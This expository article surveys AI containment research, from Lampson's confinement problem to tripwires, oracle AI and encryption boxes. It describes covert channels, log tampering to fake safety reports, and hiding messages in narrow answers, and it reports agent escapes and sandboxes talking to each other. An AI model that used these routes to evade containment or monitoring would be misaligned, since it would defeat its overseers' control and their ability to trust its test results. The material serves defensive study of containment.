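# Containment of AI systems and rules for AI research: what they can and cannot achieve

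## What it means to contain an AI system

Containing an AI system, which researchers also call boxing or confinement, means running it so that it can affect the outside world only through channels its operators have approved. Developers usually contain a new system as a precaution during testing, because they do not yet know everything it can do and want to find out before it can reach other people's computers. Much of the work is engineering, but people must also decide when to put up the barriers, who checks them and when work must stop. Research rules, meaning the guidelines, company policies and laws that govern how developers build and test AI systems before release, cover these decisions.

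Suppose a company has trained a language model and wants to test how well it finds flaws in software. An engineer sets the model up on a computer with no connection to the internet or to the company's own network, a physical separation known as an air gap. The model works inside a sandbox, software that restricts the files it can open and the programs it can run. The sandbox, the computer and the air gap together make up the container. A researcher types in a task, the model writes and runs code and prints an answer, and the researcher reads it.

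A channel is any route by which information passes into or out of the container. The researcher's keyboard and screen are channels that the company has approved. There may also be covert channels, which are routes the designers did not intend. The researcher is an operator, as is anyone else who runs the system, reads its output or acts on it. If she can also release the system, say by plugging in the network cable, she is a gatekeeper as well. The human is part of the arrangement. The entry on AI boxing at LessWrong, a discussion forum with a long interest in AI risk, describes a boxed AI as isolated from the world except for limited communication with a human liaison.

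An AI system usually "leaves" its container when the commands it issues take effect somewhere they should not, while the model itself stays on the hardware where it started. A program copying itself onto another machine can also count as leaving.

### From Lampson to Yampolskiy

The problem of containment arose in computer security long before it arose in AI. *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) describes a customer who runs somebody else's program on a shared computer and has to give it confidential data. The customer needs to be sure that the program will not pass the data to the program's owner. A leak is harder to detect than a program doing its job badly, because bad output is evidence of the failure, while a leak generally leaves no sign.

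Some of the leaks on Lampson's list are obvious, such as writing the data to a file that the owner collects later. Less obviously, the program can encode data in the amount it charges, because the owner must receive a copy of the bill. Some systems prevent one program from reading a file while another has it open for writing. Two programs can use this restriction to communicate. One opens and closes files in a prearranged pattern while the other keeps trying to open the same files, and each success or failure carries a bit. In Lampson's last example, the program varies how much it calculates and how much it uses the disk, and a second program detects the resulting changes in the machine's speed. The signal is noisy and possibly very slow, but a suitable code will get a message through as long as the effect is not zero.

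Lampson sorted these routes into storage, legitimate channels such as the bill, and covert channels such as the load on the machine, which nobody meant to carry information. In the software test, a log file that the researcher carries to her laptop on a memory stick is storage, the answer on her screen is a legitimate channel, and the time the model takes to produce that answer is a covert channel. In *The AI containment problem*, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy describes a stranger case in which an AI that controls its processor's cooling fan uses the fan to send Morse code.

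The simplest remedy is total isolation, which bars the confined program from calling any other program. Lampson dismissed it as "quite impractical". He proposed instead that any program the confined one calls must be either trusted or confined too, and that the customer must determine everything that goes into the legitimate and covert channels. The customer would therefore work out the bill, and the owner would accept or refuse it. To control the program's effect on the machine's load, the supervising software may have to slow the program down or generate pointless disk traffic. If that is too inefficient, the customer can settle for limiting how much information gets out. Lampson thought these measures might be feasible, but he doubted that anyone could rigorously identify every channel in a system of even moderate complexity.

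Lampson worried that a confined program would leak secrets to an owner who was waiting for them. When the program is an AI system, the worry is about effects of any kind, and the person reading its output may not know that she is receiving anything except an answer. *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem* (Schroeder de Witt, 2026) also argues that a cap on leaked information need not cap the harm when sender and receiver are both learned agents with a shared sense of what matters, because they can use a single bit to reveal the most damaging fact available, such as whether someone has a particular diagnosis.

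The proposal to confine a machine because of its intelligence dates back at least to 1986, when it was made by the nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler. According to *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), Drexler argued that people could confine superhuman machines physically or by rules, and so examine their results and use them safely. Vernor Vinge, a novelist and mathematics lecturer, disagreed. He used "singularity" to mean the point at which machines more intelligent than people begin to set the pace of progress, after which he thought prediction would fail.

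In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers called this idea the "leakproof" singularity. Developers would build advanced systems inside simulated worlds and watch how they behaved, letting nothing pass from the simulation to the outside. Systems that turned out well could gradually get more access, starting with limited communication. Chalmers recognized that watching a system means receiving information from it, so nobody could observe a perfectly leakproof world and there would be little point in building one. He still thought an imperfect version was worth having for early systems, but he thought it was almost certainly impossible to confine a system far beyond human intelligence.

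Yampolskiy (2011), in *Leakproofing the singularity*, set out to formalize Chalmers's problem and named it the "Artificial Intelligence Confinement Problem". It is essentially Lampson's problem with an AI in place of the customer's rented program. The container has to stop the AI from passing information out, through legitimate or covert channels, without its operators' approval. Yampolskiy also proposed a protocol for more secure confinement, which he hoped might at least delay the harm and give researchers a little more time to find a permanent solution.

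A few years later, researchers had started to treat containment as a tool for testing AI systems. Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy (2016) expected prudent research teams to test advanced systems before using them, and pointed out that testing a system of human-level intelligence or above may itself be unsafe. Their next paper, *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (2017), was for people who build sandboxes and covered programs at every level of intelligence, including those well below superintelligence.

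### Three ways containment can fail

The most familiar failure is technical. In the software test, the model might find a flaw in the sandbox and use it to run commands on the underlying machine. Or an engineer might have left a wireless card switched on, so the machine was never actually air-gapped.

Containment can also fail with every barrier intact. Suppose the model's answer includes a repair for one of the flaws it has found, and the researcher's colleagues install it on the company's servers. If the repair opens a new weakness that the model's later commands could exploit, then people who thought they were fixing a bug have given the model an opening outside the container. This kind of failure is hard to guard against because the company runs the model in order to use its output. It could avoid the risk by never installing the repairs, but then it would get no benefit from paying for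 them.

Containment can also fail because the gatekeeper, the person who decides whether to release the system, chooses to release it. The system may have persuaded her, which is the case that most interested early writers on boxing. She may also release it because a competitor is about to launch, or because it passed tests that were poor. Testing normally ends in release, so a release counts as a failure of containment only when the system was not fit to be released.

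LessWrong's entry lists two challenges for boxing: preventing the AI from interacting with the world, and preventing it from convincing someone to release it. The bad repair falls somewhere between them, but it should be listed separately because the remedies differ. A stronger sandbox does not stop people from taking a bad repair out of the building, and requiring a second gatekeeper's signature does not help if the wireless card is on.

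### Containment and alignment

Containment limits what an AI system can do, whatever its aims are, while alignment means making the system pursue the aims its developers intend. Vinge had already divided Drexler's proposal roughly this way, into physical confinement and rules built into the machine's mind, which he compared to the laws for robots in Isaac Asimov's fiction. Containing a system does not improve its aims, but a developer who could be certain that a system was aligned would have much less need to contain it. No developer is certain of this about a new model before testing it, so containment is mostly for the period when it is still unclear whether the model is aligned.

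An AI system can leave its container without being hostile or wanting to be free. Suppose the engineers in the earlier software test add a practice server on a small closed network, and the model scores a point for retrieving a certain file from it. The server has crashed, but a machine outside the network has a copy of the file, and the model can reach it through a connection the engineers forgot to remove. Training has rewarded the model for retrieving files and for trying other routes when the first one fails, and nothing in training marked this connection as out of bounds. The model uses the connection to get the file and scores the point, so containment has failed. This is reward hacking, which means scoring well on a task by a route its designers did not intend.

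Such a model is misaligned, since its developers did not intend it to go outside, but only in a small and ordinary way. The behavior they scored differed from the behavior they wanted, and such gaps are very hard to avoid. Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy argued in 2016 that some quite natural goals create incentives for a system to tamper with its test environment or copy itself onto the internet, without anyone having put those incentives there.

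Evidence of a system's good intentions, if a developer could get it, would therefore not settle whether the system will stay contained. A conscientious model that is strongly driven to complete its task may be more likely to escape flawed containment than a model that is indifferent to the task.

### Why the question is practical now

For most of this history, the AI system to be contained was imaginary. Developers now train and test models as agents, which write and run code, operate other software and carry out many steps without a person approving each one. In 2026, agents from OpenAI got onto the internet and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

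AI agents are hard to contain because they need access to other resources to do their work. An agent that repairs software needs files and programs, and often a way to download other people's code. Each of these is a channel. Lampson found total isolation impractical for a program in 1973, and it is even less practical for a modern coding agent. The assumption that a researcher reads every answer is also somewhat idealized. During training, a developer may run a model on many tasks at once and have another program score the results, so people see only a sample of what the model did.

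Models on public sale usually refuse to help with break-ins, and separate filters catch some of the requests that the models don't refuse. Testers who want to measure the most a model can do often have to turn these safeguards off, because otherwise the test mostly measures refusals rather than skill. The container may then be the main remaining barrier around a model that is less restrained than the version customers use.

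Researchers have long disagreed about how much to expect of that barrier. Babcock and colleagues value containers because they let researchers study an intelligent system while keeping a certain level of safety. Stuart Armstrong, in *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, argues that an oracle AI, which is confined and can only answer questions, is strictly safer than a general AI but still not particularly safe. Vinge called confinement "intrinsically impractical". Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, go further and argue that the fundamental limits of computing make total containment impossible even in principle. Turchin (2021), in *Catching Treacherous Turn*, considers boxing a weak solution by itself but argues that it can stop some dangerous systems when developers combine it with other measures. Advocates of research rules worry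 instead that a developer in a hurry will build a poor container or none at all.

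## The case for containing a system while it is studied

Testing an advanced AI system can itself be unsafe, and developers must choose the test conditions before they know how dangerous the system is. *The AGI Containment Problem* (Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy, 2016) bases its case for containment on this difficulty. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks. Such a system might find security flaws nobody knew about, and the test computer will probably have some. A test that would show the system to be dangerous therefore also gives it an opportunity to do harm.

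A system can cause harm without escaping its container. Babcock and colleagues expect a system that knows it is being tested to try to pass, even if it lacks the property the test is for. A developer who believes the falsified result will then release the system. So a container has to protect the test results as well as the outside world.

Babcock and colleagues argue that a system which understands its situation can look for ways around an off switch, and that containment is essentially the problem of making the switch work. They are responding to some commentators who find it reassuring that people can always switch a computer off.

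In their 2017 guidelines, Babcock and colleagues present containment as a tool for developing systems with more robust safety properties, such as value learning, where a system learns what people value and pursues it, and corrigibility, where a system helps its makers fix its faults or at least does not resist. Experience with software suggests that developers are very unlikely to get these properties right on the first try, and containment is meant to limit the harm from failed attempts. Babcock and colleagues agree with critics such as Vinge that it is "not a long-term solution".

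### The Super Mario example

Suppose researchers train a system about as capable as one of the smartest humans to play Super Mario, and reward it only for a high score. It begins with running and jumping, then explores everything else the game allows, including the bugs, which are as much a part of its world as electricity is of ours. Human players have found bugs that let them run their own code inside a Mario game. With one of these, the system could set its score to 2³¹ − 1 (about 2.1 billion), the largest number that fits in the game's four-byte score field.

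The system might stop there, but the software that passes it the score may first convert the score to a larger number format, as one test suite for Atari games does. A system that can break out of the game into the software running it, and from there onto the server, could then get a much higher score. It would have escaped two restricted environments, and its score would have risen by many orders of magnitude each time. On the server it might discover the internet and other games of Mario with low scores that it could raise.

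Babcock and colleagues say only that the result could be harmless or quite problematic. The last step is the least convincing, because a system rewarded for its own score gains nothing by raising anyone else's. The earlier steps are ordinary reward hacking, and for a while the developers might think they had a very good player.

The example also explains why they wanted containers in place early. The first system with human-level ability may emerge unexpectedly from a project with a narrower aim, and its developers would then be running it without the precautions it needs. Secure software takes years to mature, so a team that starts building a container at that point will be too late.

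### What a container has to do

One of the six requirements set by Babcock and colleagues is that a container should prevent unintended channels of communication. Internet access is the obvious one, but a program can also read deleted files left on a disk, or make a computer's circuits emit radio signals. Approved channels can also be exploited. *The AGI Containment Problem*, slides from a talk by Babcock that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute put online, points out that the programs that display text on a developer's screen also act on control codes hidden in the text. Flaws in several of these programs have let such codes run commands, so a researcher could set off an attack just by displaying the system's answer.

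Logs and debugging tools must show what the system actually computed, so the system must not be able to control them. The container should also allow reliable checks while the system runs, including tripwires, which halt the system when they detect a specified sign of danger. Runs should be reproducible, so that if a system does something odd, researchers can add instruments, run it again on the same inputs and get the same behavior. For this, all randomness should come from a recorded starting number, or seed. To learn how often the odd behavior occurs, researchers also need to try many different seeds. *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* (2026) recommends repeating each containment test with random seeds and fresh passwords.

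Researchers should be able to restore the hardware to a clean state after a test, and wiping the disk may not be enough. The MIRI slides mention malware that reprograms a hard disk's own controller, so that the disk occasionally adds malicious code to programs as the computer reads them. If a contained system did the same, the reprogrammed controller could remain in place for the next test even after the disk was wiped.

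The last requirement is isolation between tests, so that systems running at the same time or on the same hardware cannot communicate. According to the *Sept 2026 update* (2026) from Not For Private Gain, a campaign group critical of OpenAI, the company's staff noticed agents from different sandboxes using an improvised message board months before the staff understood its significance.

An air gap meets only part of the first requirement. If the model in the air-gapped software test from the previous section can edit its own log, it could try something dangerous, delete the record and get a perfect safety report. The company could then release the model because of that report, even though the air gap never failed. Air gaps are also hard to maintain, because developers make unofficial connections to get around technical problems. The MIRI slides predict that all AGI experiments will run on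 networked computers "so developers can get work done". As a likely compromise, they suggest routers that limit where messages to and from the system can go.

In 2016 no available software met all six requirements, but Babcock and colleagues thought developers could build a container that did, mostly from existing parts. Their 2017 guidelines divide the work into seven subproblems. Builders have to model what a system of a given ability might try and choose concrete mechanisms against it. They have to decide which information is sensitive, allow for human error and manipulation, and design tripwires. They also have to make sure the container still holds when one of its parts fails (graceful degradation), and decide how much convenience to give up for security.

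### Light, medium and heavy containment

Most earlier proposals assumed a superintelligent system and a developer willing to accept almost any burden to contain it. Babcock and colleagues thought few such developers existed, so they judged containment by how much it burdens the people who use it.

Light containment, which includes firewalls, operating-system sandboxes and virtual machines (simulated computers running inside a real one), takes about as much effort as adopting a software library. These tools suit groups that do not believe they have built anything dangerous and only want to keep a system from escaping before they notice a breakthrough. The tools are not very strong. Babcock and colleagues searched a public database of security flaws and found critical vulnerabilities from the previous two years in every major virtualization and sandboxing product they looked at.

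Medium containment noticeably slows or complicates the work but does not raise costs by an order of magnitude. Developers might stop a system from accumulating information about its researchers between runs, or have a separate system supervise it in real time and test that supervisor with drills. They might also buy specialized hardware, or run the system on an emulator that handles its instructions one at a time, which is slow.

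Heavy containment severely hinders a system's performance, development or usefulness. For example, the operators might allow the system to answer only a few yes-or-no questions, or put the data center somewhere very hard to reach. They might also run the system under homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer work on scrambled data so that the intermediate steps can't be read without a key kept elsewhere.

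The two papers define heavy containment, the top grade, differently. The 2016 paper defines it as the expensive kind, while the 2017 guidelines reserve the name for containment that developers have strong theoretical reason to trust. Containment that meets one definition often meets the other, but not always. The 2017 guidelines list a data center in a very inaccessible place as a heavy measure. Such a data center is expensive, but its remoteness doesn't prove that the system can't get out.

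The argument for the lower grades of containment is that competition discourages heavy containment. A developer who adopts it while rivals do not will fall behind, so in practice developers will use it rarely or not at all, however well it works. Babcock and colleagues also worry that if a container is usable only up to a point, a frustrated researcher will disable some critical part of it to get work done. They would prefer a weaker container that stays switched on.

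This is a sensible argument about what developers will accept, but what they accept may not be enough. Babcock and colleagues concede that light containment is unlikely to hold a superintelligent system, and they do not promise that medium containment would. Their case is strongest for systems that can defeat careless barriers but not careful ones. For more capable systems, any container strong enough to hold them may be too expensive for developers to use.

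*Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, November 2026) describes a prototype that gives some idea of what the middle grade requires today. An agent that takes over its supervisor, the program that enforces its permissions and keeps its logs, can rewrite both. The prototype therefore runs the agent and the supervisor in separate virtual machines and relies on the processor's hardware to keep them apart. The agent's machine has no network connection or disk of its own. Its only two outlets, one for messages and one for files, lead to the supervisor, which checks each request against a policy and records it. Even an agent that has taken full control of its own machine's operating system still has to go through the supervisor to reach anything outside that machine.

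On a development board, Airlock reduced file performance and the speed of short network messages by less than 15%, but it cut network bandwidth by half or more. Abdollahi and colleagues judge that these losses have a limited effect on typical agent tasks, which would put Airlock comfortably in the middle grade. The design still depends on the hardware, its built-in software and the supervisor being sound, and it does not close every covert channel. It also cannot detect whether a permitted action is harmful.

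### Tripwires

Babcock and colleagues distinguish semantic tripwires, which monitor the content of a system's thoughts or plans, from technical ones, which monitor only how the program is running. A semantic tripwire might halt a system that is planning to deceive its developers, while a technical one might halt a system that has modified its own code or started running code where it should not. Developers can build technical tripwires without knowing how the system thinks. In 2017 nobody knew what algorithms an AGI would use, so the guidelines put off the design of semantic tripwires and recommended work on technical ones.

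Developers now have something closer to a semantic tripwire. *OpenAI slows frontier AI training after Hugging Face breach, adds new safeguards* (Virtualization Review, 2026) reports that OpenAI runs classifiers on its models' internal activity at every token, the small unit of text a model produces at each step. The classifiers flag anything potentially concerning for further review. They fall short of reading a model's plan because they recognize patterns, and they can both miss real problems and raise false alarms.

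Turchin gives a reason why even imperfect monitoring of a system's thoughts could be valuable. A system that decides to turn against its operators will want to hide its thinking, but it cannot start hiding it before it has decided to. At least one incriminating thought must therefore be unconcealed, and a monitor has a chance to catch it, though perhaps for only a millisecond. This works only if the thoughts are readable, and Turchin acknowledges that the inner workings of most neural networks are not.

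Turchin also suggests decoys, such as a fake copy of the system's source code or an easy way to get more memory. No legitimate task requires touching them, so any attempt to is a warning. Decoys work best if the system does not know about them, and Babcock and colleagues would likewise keep the details of tripwires out of its reach. A system that could read those details could plan around the tripwires, and any tripwire it could remove would be useless.

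A tripwire also needs a way to stop the model. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, and that also stops output if Control Room itself goes down. The second feature matters because a stop mechanism may be needed just when other things are breaking. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reported that OpenAI's kill switch failed when a model got out in September. The 35 seconds also exclude the time taken to decide to intervene, which may be much longer.

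People can also ignore the alarm. Babcock and colleagues warn that developers may disable a tripwire that seems to give false alarms, "to disastrous effect". If a tripwire halts 1% of harmless runs, a developer will get about 100 false alarms in 10,000 runs, and may well stop paying attention before a real one occurs.

### Several barriers and many runs

Every mechanism described so far has flaws, so Babcock and colleagues recommend defence in depth, the use of several barriers so that the failure of one does not release the system. Ideally the barriers form layers, and a system must break the inner ones before it can attack the outer ones. Intrusion detection software should detect the first break and let developers shut the system down before it gets any further. The system would also lose its progress after each failed attempt.

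An invented example shows how much this can help. Suppose a container has three barriers, each of which fails in 1% of runs, and the system escapes only if all three fail in the same run. If the failures are independent, the chance of an escape in one run is

0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001,

or one in a million. Over 10,000 runs, the chance of at least one escape is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^10,000, which is about 1%. A single barrier of the same quality would fail about 100 times.

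Now suppose that all three barriers depend on one shared component, such as software that holds the administrator's password for each of them. The component fails in only 0.1% of runs, a tenth as often as any single barrier, but all three barriers fail when it does. The chance of at least one escape over 10,000 runs is now at least 1 − 0.999^10,000, or about 99.995%, and the developer should expect around ten escapes. Adding a fourth barrier that depends on the same component would make practically no difference. The total risk would stay near 1% only if the component failed in no more than about one run in a million.

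A tripwire that does not rely on the shared component would help more. If it catches 99% of these failures in time, the chance of an escape over the 10,000 runs drops to a little under 10%.

These calculations assume that each run is a fresh draw with the same odds, that a failed barrier always lets the system through, and that nobody makes repairs between runs. None of these assumptions is quite true of a real container. A software flaw is present in every run until somebody fixes it, though the system may find it in some runs and not in others. A system in training may also get better at finding the flaw, particularly if the runs that exploit it earn higher scores, as in the Mario example. A good reset between tests removes anything the system left on the machine, but it does not undo what the model learned in training.

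It is therefore useful to look for anything the barriers have in common. Babcock and colleagues recommend combining barriers of different types, such as a virtual machine with a restrictive programming language, because barriers of the same type tend to share weaknesses. They single out the graphics processors that AI systems run on. The driver software for these chips is very complicated and needs deep access to the machine, so a flaw in it might let a system past several barriers at once.

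An attack in a system's output can also bypass every technical layer at once, as with the bad repair in the earlier software test. Babcock and colleagues therefore consider such attacks more critical to defend against.

OpenAI adopted part of this approach in 2026. SecurityWeek reported in August that the company had redrawn its network boundaries so that taking over one workload would not be enough to reach the internet. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described sandboxing during research as the first stage of defence in depth, followed after release by monitoring and protection against misuse.

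### Turchin's limited number of uses

If the chance of an escape grows with the number of runs, one remedy is to run the system less often. This is central to Turchin's model of containment, which is based on nuclear power plants. A reactor's design makes a runaway reaction difficult to start, monitors and emergency rods stop one that starts, a concrete building holds in the radioactivity, and an exclusion zone protects people if the building fails.

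Turchin proposes four corresponding levels for AI. The first is a design that fails safely. The second combines limits on the system's ability to improve itself with monitoring to detect when it turns against its operators. The third is the box, and the fourth is a set of last-resort measures against a system that has already escaped. Turchin expects the first two levels to provide most of the protection, and gives the box about a 10% chance of stopping a malevolent system that has got past them.

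Turchin would use a powerful system as rarely as possible, because each use, or "tick", such as one question put to an oracle AI, carries some small chance of catastrophe. If that chance is 1 in 10,000 and people ask 1,000 questions, the probability of getting through them all safely is 0.9999^1,000, or about 90%. With 10,000 questions, it falls to about 37%. Turchin would therefore give repetitive work to weaker systems. To search for drugs that extend life, for instance, people could ask the oracle once for the code of a narrow program and then run that program as often as they liked.

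This way of thinking is useful for an oracle with a short list of important questions, but it is harder to apply to training, where a developer may run a model on a great many tasks before it is useful. Turchin's partial answer is that the risk per tick depends on the system's capability. A system no smarter than an average person could run a billion times without threatening the world, while one far beyond human ability might be too dangerous to run once. Turchin's "intuitive bet" is that a system equivalent to about ten people working together might be both useful and containable. Turchin also suggests that one equivalent to more than 1,000 people would break most of the barriers.

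The 1 in 10,000 figure is also only an illustration, and it would be difficult to establish for a real system. By a standard statistical rule, a developer would need about 30,000 runs without a catastrophe to be 95% confident that the rate was below 1 in 10,000. That is thirty times the 1,000 questions the developer hoped to ask, and each run would carry the risk being measured. Nuclear engineers can get much of their confidence from physics and from long records of small accidents. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, sets the goal of structured, evidence-based safety arguments like those in other dangerous industries. It concedes that they are hard to make as rigorous as in aviation or nuclear power, because new complexity emerges at each level of AI capability.

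Turchin is more optimistic about combining many weak measures. If a developer uses 30 measures and each has a 90% chance of failing, the chance that they all fail is 0.9^30, or about 4%. Like the three-barrier example, this calculation assumes that the measures fail independently. Turchin reports that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, objects to multiplying small probabilities in this way. A sufficiently capable agent may get through every stage, and its capability would then be a shared cause of all the failures. Turchin accepts that the measures will not hold a superintelligent system and recommends using them to prevent one from developing. Independence is more plausible for systems at around human level, though someone would still have to check it for each measure.

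### Whether containers breed false confidence

Turchin also raises an objection to the whole approach. Riders who feel safe in a helmet go faster and have worse accidents, and developers with an elaborate container may try more dangerous experiments. Turchin offers no evidence about AI developers, but the worry is reasonable. A company might turn off a model's other safeguards because the model is contained, or treat a long period without an escape as a sign that it is ready for release.

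How much a container reduces risk depends on how developers respond to having one. If it makes each experiment ten times less likely to end in an escape, developers would have to run ten times as many equally risky experiments to cancel the benefit. They could also cancel it by running the same number of much riskier experiments, which seems more likely. Without a container, developers would probably test the system anyway, since they need to know what it can do.

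Babcock and colleagues are strict about what should count as a secure container, though they do not answer Turchin directly. They cite Schneier's law, that anyone can invent a security system that they themselves cannot break. The builders' own failure to break a container is therefore weak evidence that it would hold something smarter than they are. They think good security takes time and careful review by many independent experts, and this is their main reason for starting early.

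Developers can be equally strict about what they conclude from a test. *AI Sandboxes* (Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo, 2026) proposes that a claim about how a system will behave in use can be no stronger than the weakest evidence it depends on. In the paper's example, a robot passes a large set of simulated tests but then makes unsafe contact in reality, because the simulated gripper behaved better than a real one. The paper calls inferring a general guarantee from a limited test "over-claiming" and regards it as a recurring failure. By this rule, 10,000 runs without incident in a container are evidence about that model on those tasks behind those barriers, but weak evidence that the model is safe to release.

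Developers can also test the container itself. In 2016 Babcock and colleagues proposed exercises that would put a security researcher in the AI's position to see what the researcher could do. *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* recommends two kinds of trial for AI agents. In one, the network is sealed but contains planted weaknesses, to test whether the agent will find and use them. In the other, the agent's instructions say that it is offline, but it can reach a decoy network. A well-behaved agent should notice the mismatch, stop and report it. A developer who runs only the first kind does not learn how the agent behaves when somebody has wired the container wrongly.

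OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* (October 2026) describes a version of the 2016 exercise in which the company's strongest models took the researcher's place and attacked its new offline training environment. This was probably a harder test than most human reviewers could provide, but OpenAI was still testing its own container.

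## Proposals to limit what a contained system may learn and say

Even a container with no technical flaws lets out whatever its operators choose to read. Several researchers have tried to reduce this risk by narrowing the approved channels, so that the system can give only short answers or answers of a certain kind. Some would also limit what goes in, because a system with little information about its operators and hardware will be less able to exploit them. All of these limits make the system less useful.

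### Oracle AI

The best-known design of this kind is the oracle AI, which can only answer questions. Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, analyzed it in *Thinking inside the box* (2012). Their oracle runs on an isolated computer with a read-only store of background knowledge. People type questions and it replies in text. After each answer the operators reset it, so it does not remember the exchange and cannot easily carry a plan from one question to the next.

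They also suggest adding precautions to this basic design. Operators can follow rules about who may talk to the oracle and what they may ask, and can run several oracles to check one another. They can also try to shape the oracle's motives, for example by making it indifferent to an event it might otherwise try to bring about.

The reset is an easy and sensible precaution, but it erases only the oracle's memory. If the operators publish an answer and later add that year's newspapers to the background store, the oracle can read what it said before and what people did about it.

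An unconfined system can talk to people and act through every machine and account it controls. An oracle can only talk, and its operators can add further safeguards. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* therefore ranks oracles as strictly safer than general AIs. It still identifies traps, social engineering (tricking people into unsafe actions) and dependence on the oracle as dangers. Dependence can do harm even if the oracle is honest. A finance ministry that has taken an oracle's advice on taxes for ten years may no longer employ anyone who can tell whether the advice is good.

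### Safe questions and shuffled answers

Yampolskiy's 2011 protocol limits how much information passes between the system and its operators. The survey *AI Safety Landscape for Large Language Models* (2024) describes the protocol's levels of communication, with higher levels limiting both input and output more tightly. Operators start at a high level and move down gradually until they have the communication they need. Starting with tight limits makes sense because tightening them later would not undo the effect of messages the operators had already read.

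It is hard to decide when to relax these limits. A system that could say only yes or no has had little opportunity to misbehave, so its good record is weak evidence about how it would behave in a conversation. If its answers have been useful, the operators will also want more of them.

For the strict levels, Yampolskiy proposes "safe questions", which a person could answer without the system's help. Suppose a scientist has two possible cures for cancer that seem equally likely to work, and each would take about three years to develop and test. She asks the system which to try first. If exactly one works, a correct answer saves her three years half the time, or a year and a half on average. If the system lies, she gets the cure three years later than she could have. Yampolskiy suggests that a group of experts could review each question in advance.

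The harm is limited because the scientist was willing to start with either drug anyway. This advantage depends on the experts being right that both are acceptable. If one drug had a delayed side effect that only the system had noticed, a hostile system could choose that drug. The rule also excludes questions that people could never answer themselves, which are the ones for which they would most want a superintelligent system.

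A system can hide a message in its answers to safe yes-or-no questions if the operators ask enough of them. Computers commonly store a letter as eight bits, so a system that answers 80 such questions in a known order could spell out a ten-letter word. Yampolskiy's remedy, as Babcock and colleagues summarize it, is to shuffle the answers securely before the operators see them. If a simple program puts 20 answers into a random order that the system cannot predict, the system controls only how many of them are yes, which leaves 21 possible results.

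But the operators have to match each answer to its question again before they can use it, and this gives the system back its full range of choices. Shuffling can stop a string of answers from spelling out a message, but the system can still recommend a harmful combination of actions.

### How much a narrow channel can carry

Each yes/no answer carries at most one bit, so k answers can form at most 2^k distinct messages. Twenty answers can form up to 1,048,576, enough to identify one item in a list of about a million.

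A 500-word answer in ordinary English carries about 150 times as much information as the 20 yes/no answers. It has about 3,000 characters, counting spaces, and the mathematician Claude Shannon estimated that English carries roughly one bit per character, because a reader can guess most letters from the ones before. That gives a total of about 3,000 bits. A system that did not have to write natural English could fit in several times more, though its operators would probably notice the gibberish.

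| What the operators allow | Bits | Distinct messages | What they could ask for |
|---|---|---|---|
| One yes/no answer | 1 | 2 | Which of two cures to test first |
| 10 yes/no answers | 10 | 1,024 | The most promising of about 1,000 listed compounds |
| 20 yes/no answers | 20 | About 1 million | The most promising of about a million listed compounds |
| 500 words of English | About 3,000 | About 10^903 | A new compound, with reasons for trying it |

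For some purposes, 20 bits would be very valuable. A drug company with a million candidate compounds could save years of work by learning which one to test. But the company must already have the list, and the system cannot suggest a compound outside it or explain its choice. If the compound fails, the company does not learn whether the system was mistaken or lying.

The information that operators receive adds up over repeated sessions. At 20 answers per working day, they will have received 3,000 bits after 150 sessions, or about seven months. Schroeder de Witt makes the same calculation for Lampson's problem, where the most that can leak is the channel's capacity multiplied by the number of messages. A reset between sessions makes it harder for the system to spread one message over many days, but the operators' questions can reveal earlier answers. If an operator asks what to try now that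 compound 412 has failed, for example, the system can tell roughly how far the work has progressed.

Schroeder de Witt argues that limiting the number of bits sent also limits harm only if at least one of three conditions holds: the sender is not strategic, the sender and receiver lack the shared understanding needed to single out a harmful fact, or the channel is too small to carry even that fact. Small channels work well when the harm requires a lot of detail. For example, twenty bits cannot hold the text of a working computer virus. Small channels are much less reassuring when the operators will take a serious step based on a single yes or no.

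### Christiano's cryptographic box

A narrow channel is of little use if the system can also signal through the computer's heat or radio emissions. In 2010 Paul Christiano, later a prominent alignment researcher, proposed closing these routes with fully homomorphic encryption. The cryptographer Craig Gentry, who devised the first such scheme, presents it in *Computing Arbitrary Functions of Encrypted Data* as a way to let others process data without revealing it to them. Christiano wanted instead to protect the outside world from the program being run.

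The box works as follows.

1. The operators encrypt the AI and run it well away from the secret key. Without the key, nobody can tell the encrypted run from a run of some harmless program, so heat and radio emissions give away nothing useful.
2. The AI may write one program, which should be a modified version of itself that is safe.
3. The operators destroy the original AI and run an automatic safety test on the new program, still under encryption. They decrypt only the verdict.
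4. If the program fails, they never decrypt it. If it passes, they run it under encryption and decrypt only its output.

The scheme needs encryption that the AI cannot break, a key that it cannot reach, and an automatic test that no dangerous program can pass. Christiano assumed such a test for the sake of argument and agreed that certifying an AI as friendly is probably incredibly difficult. A developer who had the test would already have solved a large part of alignment.

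Christiano also described a more modest use, for problems with one correct answer that a simple program can check. For example, operators could ask for the two prime factors of a 600-digit number, smaller one first, and release the answer only if it is right. Although the answer is hundreds of digits long, the system can only choose whether to give it, so the channel carries one bit (ignoring the time the system takes). A mathematical proof could carry more information, because most theorems have many valid proofs and the system could hide a message in its choice among them. The operators could avoid this by having the checking program report only that the theorem is true.

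The length of an answer can be a poor guide to how much freedom the system has, because even a long answer leaves it little choice if only one answer is correct and a simple program can verify it. This helps in mathematics and some kinds of engineering, but few questions about medicine or policy have such an answer.

The main practical objection is the extra computation required. *FHE can't save us*, a post on LessWrong, estimates that fully homomorphic encryption multiplies the computation needed by 1,000 to 1,000,000. At those rates, an answer that normally takes one minute would take between 17 hours and almost two years on the same hardware, and a $100 million training run would cost at least $100 billion. The post also reports that multiplying two encrypted 32-bit numbers takes about nine seconds, while an ordinary processor multiplies unencrypted ones in nanoseconds. This is billions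 of times slower, so the estimated range may be too low for some operations. The post predicts that even several breakthroughs in algorithms and chips would reduce the overhead only to between 10 and 100 times.

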